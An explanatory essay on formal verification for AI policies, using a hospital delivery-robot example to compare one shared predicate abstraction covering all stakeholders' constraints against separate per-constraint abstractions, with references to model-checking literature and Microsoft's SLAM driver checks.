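# How the combined terms of many stakeholders enlarge the abstract world model used to verify an AI policy

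## What an abstract world model is and what each party's constraint asks of it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, rather than only testing it on examples. Engineers have long used it on circuits and programs, and some researchers now want to use it on AI systems that act in the world. Such a proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the world's possible states and how they change, including in response to the AI's actions. It also needs a policy, the rule the AI uses to choose an action in each state, which stays fixed during verification.

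The number of states in a model can grow exponentially with the length of the system's description, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) call the state explosion problem in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*. A verifier therefore usually works on an abstraction, a smaller model that merges states the proof doesn't need to distinguish. Which states can be merged depends on the rule being verified. When several parties each bring a rule, one party's rule may require keeping states separate that another's would allow to be merged, so a single model that serves them all may need more states.

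### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

For AI, the setting comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

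The world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than a single one because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some things, above all human behaviour. The model can include a class of ways a person might behave, and the verifier must then show that the policy is acceptable under every one of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification encode "societal risk criteria", ideally settled by collective deliberation. They see it as an advantage that parties with little trust in one another could all audit the same specification, much as states verify one another's compliance with nuclear treaties. One of their examples, a system that manages a shared data centre, combines terms from several sources: business agreements on who gets which resources, legal caps on computing, and protection against break-ins.

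They require the world model to be detailed enough to express the specifications of interest, but not complete. It should also cover every future effect that bears on those specifications and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. In a footnote, they add that a more abstract state space may make verification more tractable, though its predictions may be less accurate. Combining the two proposals creates a difficulty, because the more parties take part in the deliberation, the more terms the model must be able to express. Their definition permits a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them, so it leaves open whether everybody's terms belong in the same one.

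The main funded attempt to build tools of this kind is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, its director Ammann judges that early international agreement on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which powerful AI is deployed only through verification, has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on general tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. A 2024 call for proposals, again titled *Safeguarded AI*, sought bargaining solutions for "irreconcilable differences" between stakeholders, and Ammann still wants methods by which diverse groups can deliberate over acceptable risks and aggregate their preferences. Bargaining can decide which constraints go in and how strict they are, but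 it does little to reduce the number of terms, since a compromise between a hospital ward and its pharmacy will still mention both distances and drawers.

### A delivery robot and three constraints

For example, the state of a robot that carries medicines around a hospital could have four parts: the distance d to the nearest person (0 to 9 metres), the speed v (0 to 4), the battery level b (0 to 9), and whether a drawer is locked or unlocked. The world model then has 10 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 full states, called concrete states.

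At each step, the model allows d to rise by 1, fall by 1 or stay the same, because people can walk where they like. The policy sets the next speed based on the current distance. If d is 5 or less, the new speed is max(v − 1, 1), so the robot slows down but keeps moving. Otherwise the new speed is min(v + 1, 4). The robot starts at d = 9 and v = 0.

With the policy fixed, the abstract world model is a transition system. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, defines a transition system by a set of initial states and a relation that lists which states can follow which. A constraint that says "this must never happen" marks some states as error states, and the verifier has to decide whether any sequence of steps leads from an initial state to an error state.

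The robot's model needs no probabilities, but many world models do. These are usually written as Markov decision processes, in which each state offers a choice of actions and each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) explains that once a policy chooses the action in every state, the result is a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no choices.

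Three parties each have a constraint. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of each state, and a party's vocabulary is the set of predicates in its constraint.

| Party | What must never happen | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | v ≥ 3 while d ≤ 2 | "v ≥ 3", "d ≤ 2" |
| Facilities | v ≥ 1 while b ≤ 1 | "v ≥ 1", "b ≤ 1" |
| Pharmacy | drawer unlocked while d ≤ 4 | "unlocked", "d ≤ 4" |

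The combined vocabulary has six predicates. Patients and pharmacy both care about distance, but they cut it at different points.

The policy obeys the patients' constraint even in the worst case, when the robot is at full speed and a person is walking straight towards it. The robot can be moving at speed 4 at d = 6 and still be at 4 when d reaches 5. Its speed then drops by one unit for each metre the distance shrinks, to 3 at d = 4, 2 at d = 3 and 1 at d = 2. The facilities and pharmacy constraints are used only for counting distinctions. The example isn't meant to show that the robot satisfies them, because the speed rule doesn't depend on the battery or the drawer and the example gives no rule for how either changes.

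### Cells and false alarms

An abstraction groups the concrete states into cells and treats each cell as one state. Predicate abstraction, the usual way to choose the cells, puts two states in the same cell when they agree on every predicate in a chosen set. The abstract model has a step from one cell to another whenever some state in the first can step to some state in the second. It is therefore an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the concrete model allows and possibly more.

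Clarke and colleagues use an American traffic light to show how an abstract model can allow behaviour that the concrete model doesn't. The light runs from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstract model merges green and yellow into one cell called "go". Because green can step to yellow, "go" can step to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. A verifier checking that red always comes round again would report this as a violation, although no real light of this design behaves that way. A violation that occurs in the abstract model but not in the concrete one is called a spurious counterexample.

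The robot example also produces a false alarm. The patients' two predicates, near (d ≤ 2) and fast (v ≥ 3), sort the robot's 1,000 states into four cells. The robot starts in far-and-slow. The abstract model has a step from there to far-and-fast, since a distant robot speeds up, and another from far-and-fast to near-and-fast, which the patients forbid. This second step exists only because a robot doing 4 at d = 3 would drop to 3 just as the person came within 2 metres. The worst-case calculation shows that the real robot never does more than 2 at d = 3. But the abstract model doesn't distinguish d = 3 from d = 9, where the robot may well be doing 4.

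So the patients' own vocabulary is too coarse to prove the patients' own constraint, even though the policy obeys it.

### Sound and conclusive

An abstraction is sound if any safety it proves also holds in the concrete model. It is conclusive for a constraint if it is fine enough to settle that constraint. Because an abstraction can be sound without being conclusive, the claim that its proofs can be trusted only if it distinguishes every predicate in the specification is too strong. If a sound abstraction leaves out the pharmacy's terms, it may fail to settle the pharmacy's constraint, but it will not give the pharmacy a false certificate.

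An abstract world model can be sound without distinguishing between any states. Suppose all 1,000 of the robot's states are in a single cell, and a cell counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The cell contains an unsafe state and the robot starts in that cell, so the verifier raises the alarm before the first step. This model is sound because it can never certify any robot, including an unsafe one. Rümmer likewise defines abstract error states as cells that contain at least one error state, and lets refinement start from an empty set of predicates, which is the one-cell model.

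The stronger claim has support in the soundness theorem of Clarke and colleagues, which assumes an "appropriate" abstraction, one in which all members of a cell agree on every atomic statement in the specification. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* include the same condition in the definition of an abstraction function, where states that share a cell must share their labels. The condition matters because these works deal with a whole temporal logic, whose formulas can require a predicate to be true as well as false, and because in Clarke's construction a cell inherits the labels of all its members. Suppose the rule is "the drawer is always locked" and a cell mixes locked with unlocked states. The cell inherits the label "locked" from some of its members, so a checker that looks for that label would wrongly pass the rule. Requiring agreement within each cell prevents this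 error. Counting every mixed cell as unsafe also prevents it, and is enough for constraints of the "never" kind.

Distinctions between states help make verification conclusive, but again they need not come from the terms in a party's constraint. For example, the predicate v ≤ max(1, d − 1) appears in nobody's constraint. It allows every speed from d = 5 upwards and caps the speed at 3 for d = 4, at 2 for d = 3 and at 1 for anything closer. These limits are the worst-case speeds from the earlier calculation. The robot starts in a state that satisfies the predicate, and every step from such a state leads to another that does. Every state that the patients forbid fails the predicate. An abstraction with just two cells, one for states that satisfy the predicate and one for states that don't, therefore proves the patients' constraint, which the patients' four cells could not do. Neither of the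 two cells separates near from far or fast from slow.

To prove that the policy obeys a "never" constraint, the verifier therefore needs an abstraction that can express a boundary between the starting states and the forbidden states, one that no step crosses from the starting side. The party's vocabulary describes the forbidden states, but it may be neither sufficient nor necessary for drawing the boundary. It is still the natural place to start, because nobody knows the right boundary in advance and finding it is most of the work of finding the proof.

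Neither of the patients' models can be used to verify the pharmacy's constraint. Every cell in both the four-cell and two-cell models contains some state with an unlocked drawer and a person within 4 metres, so every cell, including the starting one, counts as unsafe. No proof is possible, however careful the robot is with its drawer. Dividing distance more finely would not help, because people can approach at any time. The pharmacy cannot get a proof until the model includes some distinction about the drawer. The facilities department likewise cannot get one without some distinction about the battery.

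Leaving a party's distinctions out of an abstraction therefore loses that party its proof but does not expose anyone to a false one. A safe robot may stay in the storeroom because the verifier cannot clear it. This holds only if the verifier checks the pharmacy's constraint and the concrete world model includes a drawer. If the modeller left the drawer out altogether, nobody could even state the constraint. The granularity requirement in Dalrymple et al. guards against this by requiring the world model to be able to express everybody's terms, but it does not require each abstraction of that model to keep them all.

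All the parties' terms matter under a more demanding standard, strong preservation. An abstraction is weakly preserving for a language, in the sense used in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, if every formula of the language that holds in the abstract model also holds in the concrete one. This corresponds to soundness. Strong preservation adds the converse, so the abstract model gives the right answer to every formula in the language. For several well-known temporal languages, *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* identifies the coarsest partition of the states with this property, and no strongly preserving model of the usual kind can have fewer abstract states. Adding a party's predicates to the language can only split that partition further or leave it unchanged. To answer any question in any party's terms, a hospital's model would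 have to account for all of those terms. But checking three fixed constraints takes only three answers, and the two-cell model shows that a single answer may need only two abstract states.

Each party's constraint requires some distinctions, and different parties mostly need different ones. The possible approaches differ in whether one model must contain them all. A verifier can build a single abstraction in everybody's terms and check every constraint on it, build a small abstraction for each constraint, or start with almost no distinctions and add one only where a proof fails because that distinction is missing.

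## The case for one shared abstraction in every party's terms

The hospital could build one abstract model that uses every party's predicates and check all the constraints on it. Much of the case for this is about trust. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted parties with little trust in one another to audit the same specification, and a shared abstraction would let them audit the same model as well. Somebody has to confirm that the abstract model allows everything the concrete one does, and with a shared model they do so only once. If the pharmacy later adds another rule about drawers and distances, the verifier can check it on the existing model. The parties' combined predicates may also allow a proof that no party could get from its own predicates alone.

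### The common refinement

Each party's predicates divide the robot's 1,000 states into four cells, but the boundaries differ from party to party. The common refinement is the coarsest partition that keeps all of these distinctions, so two states share a cell only if they share one in every party's partition. It splits the robot's distance into three bands (0–2, 3–4 and 5–9 metres) and its speed into three (0, 1–2 and 3–4), while the battery and the drawer contribute two values each. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells.

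Each party can still read this model. If the pharmacy ignores speed and battery, for instance, the 36 cells merge into its own four. The verifier can also still prove everything it could prove on a party's own partition, provided it works out the steps between cells exactly. Every path through the finer model corresponds to a path through the coarser one, so if the coarser model has no path to an error state, neither does the finer one.

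The patients' constraint still can't be proved with 36 cells. Some cells group speeds 3 and 4 at distances of 3 to 4 metres, so they include a robot moving at speed 4 at d = 3, which produces the same false alarm as before. Suppose the hospital's insurer now joins, with a rule against travelling at full speed while the drawer is unlocked. This adds the predicate v ≥ 4, which brings the total to 48 cells and makes the patients' constraint provable. The proof needs the patients' own two predicates as well as the pharmacy's d ≤ 4 and the insurer's v ≥ 4, which those two parties introduced without the patients' rule in mind.

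A small program in Jhala, Podelski and Rybalchenko's *Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification* works in the same way. The program starts with y ≥ z, counts x upwards until x ≥ y, and then asserts that x ≥ z. The verifier proves the assertion with two predicates, y ≥ z and x ≥ y, neither of which is the assertion itself. With only one of them, it would raise a false alarm.

### Predicate abstraction step by step

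Graf and Saidi (1997), in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, showed how to build such a model automatically once a user has chosen the predicates. They suggest starting with the predicates in the property, split into their simplest parts, and consider it essential to include the conditions that decide when the system can take each step. These conditions come from the system, so they may not appear in any party's terms. For example, the robot's policy switches from accelerating to braking at d ≤ 5, a threshold that none of the parties mentions.

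Each consistent combination of truth values forms a cell, and the verifier then has to find the steps between cells. Graf and Saidi used the theorem prover PVS for this. Many later tools use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values make a given formula over numbers and other data true. For example, to check for a step from the cell "d ≥ 5 and v = 4" to the cell "d is 3 or 4, and v = 3", the verifier uses the solver to search for a state in the first cell that can move to a state in the second. The solver returns d = 5 and v = 4, which can become d = 4 and v = 3, so the verifier adds the step to the abstract model. If no such state existed, the verifier would leave the step out.

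The search begins in the cell that contains the initial state and follows steps until it finds no new cells. For the patients' constraint, only the four predicates on distance and speed in the proof above matter, and they give nine cells. The search reaches six:

| Cell reached | Cells it can step to |
|---|---|
| d 5–9, v 0–2 | itself; d 5–9, v 3; d 3–4, v 0–2 |
| d 5–9, v 3 | d 5–9, v 4; d 5–9, v 0–2; d 3–4, v 0–2 |
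| d 5–9, v 4 | itself; d 5–9, v 3; d 3–4, v 3 |
| d 3–4, v 3 | d 5–9, v 0–2; d 3–4, v 0–2; d 0–2, v 0–2 |
| d 3–4, v 0–2 | itself; d 5–9, v 0–2; d 0–2, v 0–2 |
| d 0–2, v 0–2 | itself; d 3–4, v 0–2 |

The search never reaches the two cells that the patients forbid, with d at most 2 and v at 3 or 4, so the robot obeys their constraint. It also never reaches a state with v at 4 and the robot 3 or 4 metres away, which caused the false alarm.

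Graf and Saidi point out that storing the finished graph takes few resources compared with computing it. A standard model checker can then use the graph to check any temporal formula that makes a claim about all paths. This supports the idea that parties can check new properties on a shared model with little extra computation, as does the fact that whatever the prover has established for one partition remains true for any finer one. When the insurer adds a new predicate, the verifier can keep its earlier results and test only what it could not prove before.

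Their main test was a protocol from Philips that sends messages in packets and gives up after a limited number of retries. Using 19 predicates taken from the protocol's own conditions, the tool built a graph of 475 abstract states and 685 transitions in five hours on a workstation of the time. Nineteen predicates allow more than half a million combinations of truth values, so a long vocabulary need not produce a large reachable graph. Earlier proofs of the protocol needed people to supply strong auxiliary facts, but this one ran without help once the predicates were chosen.

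Graf and Saidi checked the rules about confirmations on that graph. But they then built a separate, coarser abstraction to show that the received messages matched the sent ones, even though they already had the richer model.

### Testing each predicate separately

Working out the steps exactly takes a lot of computation, because a single cell may have exponentially many possible targets. Graf and Saidi's procedure takes less. For each cell and each kind of step, it checks separately whether each predicate is true after every such step or false after every such step. If the prover can confirm neither, the procedure allows both values. This takes at most two prover calls per predicate for each kind of step, plus one to check that the step is possible.

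*Boolean and Cartesian Abstraction for Model Checking C Programs* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2001) formally defines this shortcut as a Cartesian abstraction. The abstraction keeps the truth values that each predicate can take individually and allows every combination of them, whether or not that combination can actually occur, so it loses any link between the predicates.

Testing the predicates separately is enough to lose the proof for the robot. From the cell "d ≥ 5 and v = 4", a step may bring the person to 4 metres or leave the robot at speed 4, but not both, because the distance can drop to 4 only from d = 5, where the policy brakes. When the verifier tests d ≤ 4 and v ≥ 4 separately, both results are unknown, so the resulting model includes a robot moving at speed 4 within 4 metres of a person. From there the robot can step to speed 3 at 2 metres, which the patients forbid. The separate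 tests lose the link between the pharmacy's predicate and the insurer's, and such links between parties made the shared model useful to the patients.

Treating braking and accelerating as separate kinds of step removes the false alarm, because each then has one definite result. From the same cell, braking always leaves the robot at speed 3, and accelerating always leaves the person at least 5 metres away. Ball and colleagues make the same repair by separating the branches of a program. They also keep alternative outcomes apart instead of merging them, and try both values of an unknown predicate before taking the next step. They describe the loss that remains after all three repairs as practically negligible, and they used their tools to check properties of a Windows NT serial-port driver with a few thousand lines of code.

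Some loss remains where one cell has several possible successors. In one of their examples, x starts at 5, y is some other number, and the program copies y into x. The predicates are x > 5, x < 5 and y = 5. After the copy, x must be above or below 5. But when each predicate is tested separately, x > 5 and x < 5 are both unknown, so the abstract model allows both to be false, which would mean x is still 5.

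An exact answer can require fewer tests than it first appears. With k predicates, there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ true-or-false conditions that a verifier could test. *Abstract and Model Check while you Prove* (Saïdi and Shankar, 1999) proves that the verifier needs at most 3ᵏ − 1 tests to find the most precise abstraction of a given set of states, because every condition is a conjunction of simple "or" statements that it can test individually. For the original three parties' six predicates, that is at most 728 tests instead of about 18 quintillion.

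Saïdi and Shankar also verified the Philips protocol again, using five predicates, and PVS built the abstraction in about 100 seconds. This run came two years after the five-hour one and used a new algorithm, so the choice of predicates may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a short list of well-chosen predicates can do better than a long list collected by rule. In a shared model, the parties' constraints determine much of the list.

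### Questions about what can happen

The shared model cannot settle every new question the parties put to it. An over-approximation can prove that something never happens, but it cannot in general prove that something is possible, because it may include steps the real system cannot take. For example, the facilities department might ask whether a person can always reach the robot within three steps. In the table, the cell "d 5–9, v 0–2" is two steps from the cell "d 0–2, v 0–2", but a person 9 metres away needs seven steps to come within 2 metres.

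States in the same cell can have different futures. A person can come within 4 metres in one step from d = 5 but not from d = 9. A partition is stable if, whenever one state in a cell has a step into some cell, every other state in the original cell also has a step into that cell. The corresponding relation between states is a bisimulation. It pairs two states only if they agree on all the parties' predicates and each step from either state has a matching step from the other, with the resulting states also paired. Paired states satisfy the same formulas in the usual branching-time logics, such as CTL, which can express both "always" and "possibly", so a verifier can merge them without changing whether any such formula holds.

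The partition refinement algorithm finds the coarsest such partition. It starts with the cells that the predicates define. It then picks one cell, the splitter, and divides every cell into the states that can step into the splitter and those that can't. It repeats this with other splitters, including the newly created cells, until no cell can be divided further. No coarser stable partition exists, because the algorithm separates two states only when their futures differ.

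The robot has 50 combinations of distance and speed. Starting from the patients' two predicates, the algorithm separates d = 3 from all greater distances, because only from there can a person come near (d ≤ 2) in one step. It then separates d = 4 from the rest because a person there can reach d = 3, and so on until each distance has cells of its own. Speeds merge slightly better. Up to 5 metres, the policy turns speeds 0, 1 and 2 all into 1, so they stay together, and from 6 metres it turns both 3 and 4 into 4. The algorithm ends with 34 cells, whereas the search in the table proved the patients' constraint with nine, and the single predicate v ≤ max(1, d − 1) proved it with two. The pharmacy's d ≤ 4 adds no cells, because every distance is already separate, but the facilities department's v ≥ 1 raises the number to 40. A model that can answer every question about this robot therefore needs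 40 cells for 50 combinations, which is hardly an abstraction.

Saïdi and Shankar can prove that some path exists without using a stable partition. They approximate some parts of a formula from above and others from below, so that whatever they prove about the abstract version also holds for the concrete one. However, an attempted proof may be inconclusive.

### Abstractions that exchange information

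Parties can also share results without sharing one partition. *Systematic Design of Program Analysis Frameworks* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) introduced the reduced product, which runs two abstractions together and uses each one's results to sharpen the other's. Suppose that at some point in the search, one party's abstraction gives v ≤ max(1, d − 1) and another's gives d ≤ 4. Together these imply v ≤ 3, which neither implies alone. A plain product would keep both statements without deriving the new bound. The reduced product replaces each statement with the strongest consequence of the pair that its abstraction can express. If one of the abstractions can express a limit on speed, it now records v ≤ 3.

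The lecture *Reduced Product in Abstract Interpretation* (Nečas, 2023) presents the reduced product as a more feasible alternative to designing one universal abstraction. The abstractions it combines can be quite different. For example, *A Framework for Combining Algebraic and Logical Abstract Interpretations* (Cousot, Cousot and Mauborgne, 2010) uses a reduced product to join algebraic abstractions to logical ones.

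However, each component can record only what its own terms can express. The patients' proof depends on the fact that the robot never moves at full speed within 4 metres of a person. Of the two terms needed to state this, the pharmacy's abstraction has only the 4-metre threshold, the insurer's has only full speed, and the patients' has neither. Exchanging information between the abstractions doesn't recover the fact if each tracks only a set of its own four cells. The common refinement can express it because it has a cell for each combination. Graf and Saidi report something similar for systems made of several components. They could build a separate abstract graph for each component and combine the results, but this generally gave a weaker model and wasn't worthwhile on their examples.

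### Parties who use words differently

The hospital's parties agree on how the world works and differ only in which distinctions they need. In other cases, stakeholders may use the same word for different things or disagree about what happens next. Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system should do, have studied how to merge models in such cases.

*A Framework for Multi-Valued Reasoning over Inconsistent Viewpoints* (Easterbrook and Chechik, 2001) represents each stakeholder's view as a state machine. An analyst writes a signature map, which matches states and variables across the views and gives them common names. A value map then combines the stakeholders' answers. With two stakeholders, a statement in the merged model can be true for both, false for both, true only for the first, or true only for the second. A model checker assigns one of these four values to each temporal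 property it checks.

Their example merges two descriptions of how a telephone receives calls. In one, the person who answers can put the receiver down without losing the call, and in the other this cuts the call off. Both descriptions satisfy the rule that a connected person can hang up. Only one satisfies the rule that no connection starts before somebody answers, because the other counts a ringing phone as connected. "Connected" had a different meaning in each description, and matching variables by name had hidden this. A shared predicate therefore depends on the parties agreeing on what it means. The same problem could arise in the hospital if the patients measured d from the robot's edge and the pharmacy from its drawer.

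One of the telephone descriptions also lacks the other's variable for whether a caller is selected, so the value map uses the answer of whichever party has one. The merged model therefore shows agreement that nobody can be connected without a selected caller, although one description cannot express that rule. This is convenient, but the result no longer shows whether two parties agreed or only one had an opinion. Easterbrook and Chechik distinguish six such gaps, according to whether a view lacks the variable, the state, or one or both ends of a transition. The analyst can choose a rule for each. For example, a party might insist that its own states have no other outgoing transitions, but answer "maybe" about transitions out of states it never described.

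*Merging Partial Behavioural Models* (Uchitel and Chechik, 2004) treats a party that lacks a term as indifferent to it. Each party's model consists of labelled actions, some required and some merely possible, and has an alphabet of the actions it covers. When an action lies outside one party's alphabet, the merged model follows the other party's model and leaves the indifferent party's state unchanged. The paper merges two policies in this way. The first lets at least two processes hold a read lock, and the second keeps writers apart from readers and from each other. The first policy has no actions for writing, so a write doesn't change its part of the merged state.

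The parties' indifference does not always determine a single merged model. In another of Uchitel and Chechik's examples, one party requires an action c and has no other actions in its alphabet. The other party allows c only after an action a or an action b, and insists on neither. To guarantee c, the merged model has to guarantee a or b. This gives two minimal merged models, neither of which refines the other, and Uchitel and Chechik leave the modeller to choose between them. The evidence for both frameworks consists of small worked examples, and Uchitel and Chechik note that they had not yet experimented with merging in practice. In *Basic Problems in Multi-View Modeling*, Reineke and Tripakis consider a single model of every aspect of a complex system "difficult, if not impossible", and instead study how to keep separate views consistent.

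The hospital does not have to choose between a and b as long as its parties accept the same concrete world model, because that model already determines which steps exist. A predicate unknown to one party is then easy to handle. The pharmacy has no term for the battery, so each of its cells contains states at every battery level. The common refinement splits each cell at the facilities department's threshold, b ≤ 1, and both parts keep the pharmacy's labels for the drawer and the distance. The split can rule out steps that no real robot could take, but it does not change what the pharmacy's constraint means.

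## The case for a separate abstraction for each constraint

The pharmacy could also keep its own four cells and leave the battery out. The verifier would then build a small abstraction for each constraint, prove that constraint on it, and start again with a new abstraction for the next party. Nobody would have to merge vocabularies. This works only if proofs on unrelated abstractions together provide a guarantee about one robot.

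### Why separate proofs add up

Let B be the set of all behaviours allowed by a fixed concrete world model and policy, where a behaviour is a sequence of states beginning in an initial state. Because the patients' abstraction over-approximates the concrete model, a proof of the patients' constraint on it covers every behaviour in B. Clarke, Grumberg and Long use a step of this kind in *Model Checking and Abstraction* to verify a program through an abstract model of it. The same holds for the pharmacy's abstraction and constraint. Together, the two proofs show that every behaviour in B satisfies both constraints.

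The argument doesn't involve comparing the two abstractions, so they can group the states in different ways, have no predicate in common, or come from different tools. Neogi's *Utilizing the Structure of Safety Properties to Aid in the Verification* describes a related method for systems made of several parts. The verifier checks each local property on the part it describes, and the whole system meets its specification if the local properties together imply that specification.

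The pharmacy can't prove its constraint holds until the robot has a rule for its drawer. Suppose the controller locks the drawer if the current distance d is 5 metres or less, and otherwise may lock or unlock it. The pharmacy's own four cells are then enough for the proof, because a person can be within 4 metres at the next step only if d is now 5 or less, and in that case the controller locks the drawer.

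A verifier can use some of a stakeholder's predicates without including them all. This weakens the argument for a shared model based on the patients' nine-cell proof, which used predicates from the pharmacy and the insurer. The separate abstractions have nine and four cells, 13 in total, compared with 48 in the model that combines everyone's predicates.

### Where the argument breaks

Both proofs must be about the same policy B. Suppose that after the patients' proof is finished, an engineer adds the drawer rule and also lowers the braking threshold from 5 metres to 3 to speed up the rounds. The pharmacy's proof succeeds on the new policy. The hospital now has two correct certificates, but the robot is unsafe. It can be moving at speed 4 when a person is 3 metres away and at speed 3 when the person is 2 metres away, which the patients forbid. Each certificate is true of the policy the verifier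 checked, but neither policy has passed both checks.

Different world models cause a similar problem. If the patients' team models only the night shift and the pharmacy's team models only the day shift, the robot never has both guarantees at the same time. In general, two proofs on different models jointly cover only the behaviours that both models allow. If both models allow everything that can really happen, the conjunction still holds for the real robot. But if each model rests on an assumption, the joint guarantee holds only when both assumptions are true.

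The proofs must also cover all behaviours. If one check examines only the first 20 steps, the conjunction is proved only for those 20 steps, however thorough the other check is. The argument covers only constraints joined by "and", so it doesn't apply to questions that combine the parties' terms, such as the total probability of any violation.

### Cutting the model down to one constraint

A verifier with only one constraint to prove can often remove most of the model before starting the proof. It can do this with cone-of-influence reduction, which drops every variable that cannot affect the constraint. To find the variables to keep, the verifier starts with those in the constraint, adds any variable that helps determine their next values, and repeats this for the added variables until there are none left to add.

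The patients' constraint involves distance and speed. The next speed depends on both, and the next distance depends only on the current distance, so the cone contains just these two variables and the model shrinks from 1,000 states to 50. The pharmacy's cone contains the distance and the drawer, which gives 20 states. The facilities department's constraint involves speed and battery, and speed depends on distance, so only the drawer drops out and 500 states remain. None of these reductions reduces accuracy, because the remaining variables change exactly as they did in the full model.

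Program slicing applies the same idea to program text, keeping only the statements that can affect a chosen value at a chosen point. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) mentions the Bandera project, which explored using slicing to reduce the state space of Java programs.

These reductions achieve little when most variables affect one another. Suppose the policy also reduces the speed by one unit at every step while the battery is at 1 or below. The next speed now depends on the battery, so the patients' cone grows to 500 states, even though a low battery can only make the robot slower.

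Localization reduction, which Robert Kurshan introduced, can deal with this case. The verifier keeps the rules for some variables and frees the others, which may then take any value at any step. With the battery free, the abstract robot may brake at any moment. It has more behaviours than the real robot but only 50 states, and the patients' proof still works because extra braking never breaks the bound v ≤ max(1, d − 1). Freeing the distance instead would ruin the proof, since a person could then be 9 metres away at one step and 2 metres away at the next.

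The verifier has to choose the right variables to free. Barner, Geist and Gringauze, in *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking*, describe localization as completely automatic but still hampered by computational complexity, which their own algorithms only partly overcome.

Localization keeps or drops a whole variable, whereas predicates can keep part of the information about one. Neogi, like Graf and Saidi, starts from the predicates in the safety property, but then orders them by how many continuous variables each involves, so that the verifier computes as few continuous variables as possible. In systems with such variables, their number can matter more than the number of cells, because the computation needed to find the exact set of reachable states grows exponentially with it. One approximate method that Neogi surveys could handle no more than four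 continuous variables. A constraint that concerns two quantities may therefore be provable on its own even when a model with ten is too large to verify.

### Merging states for one formula

When the world model has probabilities, fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain, which the verifier can shrink by merging bisimilar states. These are states with the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking* (Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, 2007) relaxes the condition on labels, so that two states need only agree on the formulas in a given set F. The merged chain then gives the right answer to every formula that combines members of F with "and", "not" and "until". *Bisimulation minimisation and probabilistic model checking* (Kemna, 2006) calls this formula-dependent lumping.

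To find how likely the system is to reach a goal while avoiding certain bad states, the algorithm starts with three groups: states from which success is certain, states from which it is impossible, and all the rest. It merges each of the first two groups into a single state, then splits the third until the states in each group have matching probabilities. If the merged chain has to preserve every label, the algorithm must instead start with a separate group for each combination of labels that occurs. A deadline also makes the starting partition somewhat finer, because a system that is certain to reach the goal eventually may not reach it in time.

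Katoen and colleagues compared the two kinds of merging on a protocol in which processes toss coins to decide which one may use a shared resource. The formula they checked was for the probability that process 1 gets the resource first. The times below include both the merging and the check.

| Processes | Full model | Merged, all labels kept | Merged for one formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27,600 states, 0.05 s | 5,224 states, 0.21 s | 785 states, 0.03 s |
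| 5 | 308,800 states, 0.84 s | 18,501 states, 3.0 s | 2,159 states, 0.51 s |
| 6 | 3,377,344 states, 9.6 s | over 10,000 s for merging | 5,166 states, 7.1 s |

Keeping all the labels made verification slower than using the full model, and impractical with six processes. Merging states for one formula was faster than either, but only slightly faster than using the full model.

The contrast is sharper for a server that polls a ring of stations. Merging states while keeping all the labels removed none of them. With 15 stations, the full model has 737,280 states, but 45 are enough to find the probability that station 1 is served before any other. The time fell from 32 seconds to 0.6. With a deadline in the formula, the merged model had 151 states. The contrast probably arises because the labels distinguish every station, while the formula only distinguishes station 1 from the others. A world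 model with a label for each stakeholder's concern could behave similarly.

Other cases gave smaller gains. For two linked clusters of 256 workstations each, merging states while keeping all labels halved the model's 2.4 million states. Merging for a formula about service quality within 40 time units left about 227,000 states and cut the time from 121 seconds to 46. For a question about long-run service quality, halving the model made the check slower, because the numerical method needed more iterations on the smaller chain. On a leader-election protocol, merging removed almost all the states but saved little or no time.

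Algorithms of this type also typically need the entire reachable state space before they can merge anything, as Dehnert, Katoen and Parker point out. Merging therefore speeds up the calculation on a model that the verifier can already build, but it doesn't help if the world model is too large to build. Cone-of-influence reduction and localization avoid this problem because they work from the model's description.

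### Microsoft's driver checks

Microsoft used separate abstractions on an industrial scale for more than a decade. Its SLAM engine checks whether device drivers, the programs through which Windows operates hardware, follow rules about how they may call the operating system. One rule requires a driver to alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. Static Driver Verifier (SDV) packages SLAM with a set of rules and a hand-written model of the rest of Windows.

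*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) defines a check as a run on one driver for one rule. The largest test checked 69 drivers written for the Windows Driver Model, an older programming interface, against each of 83 rules, for 5,727 checks in total. For each check, SLAM turns the driver into a Boolean program, which keeps the driver's branches, loops and procedure calls but has variables that record only whether certain predicates are true. The first predicates come from the rule, and SLAM adds more if the proof needs them. SLAM removes assignments that cannot affect these predicates, and it allows a branch to go either way if it doesn't track the branch's condition.

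*Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the saving with a driver of 100,000 lines. To check one lock, SLAM might need only one Boolean variable, so the model has about 200,000 states, two for each line. Ball and colleagues expected that whether a driver obeys a rule would depend on only a small part of its state. When they ran 64 rules on 26 sample drivers, SLAM tracked an average of about eight predicates at each point in the program, and eight predicates allow at most 256 combinations of truth values.

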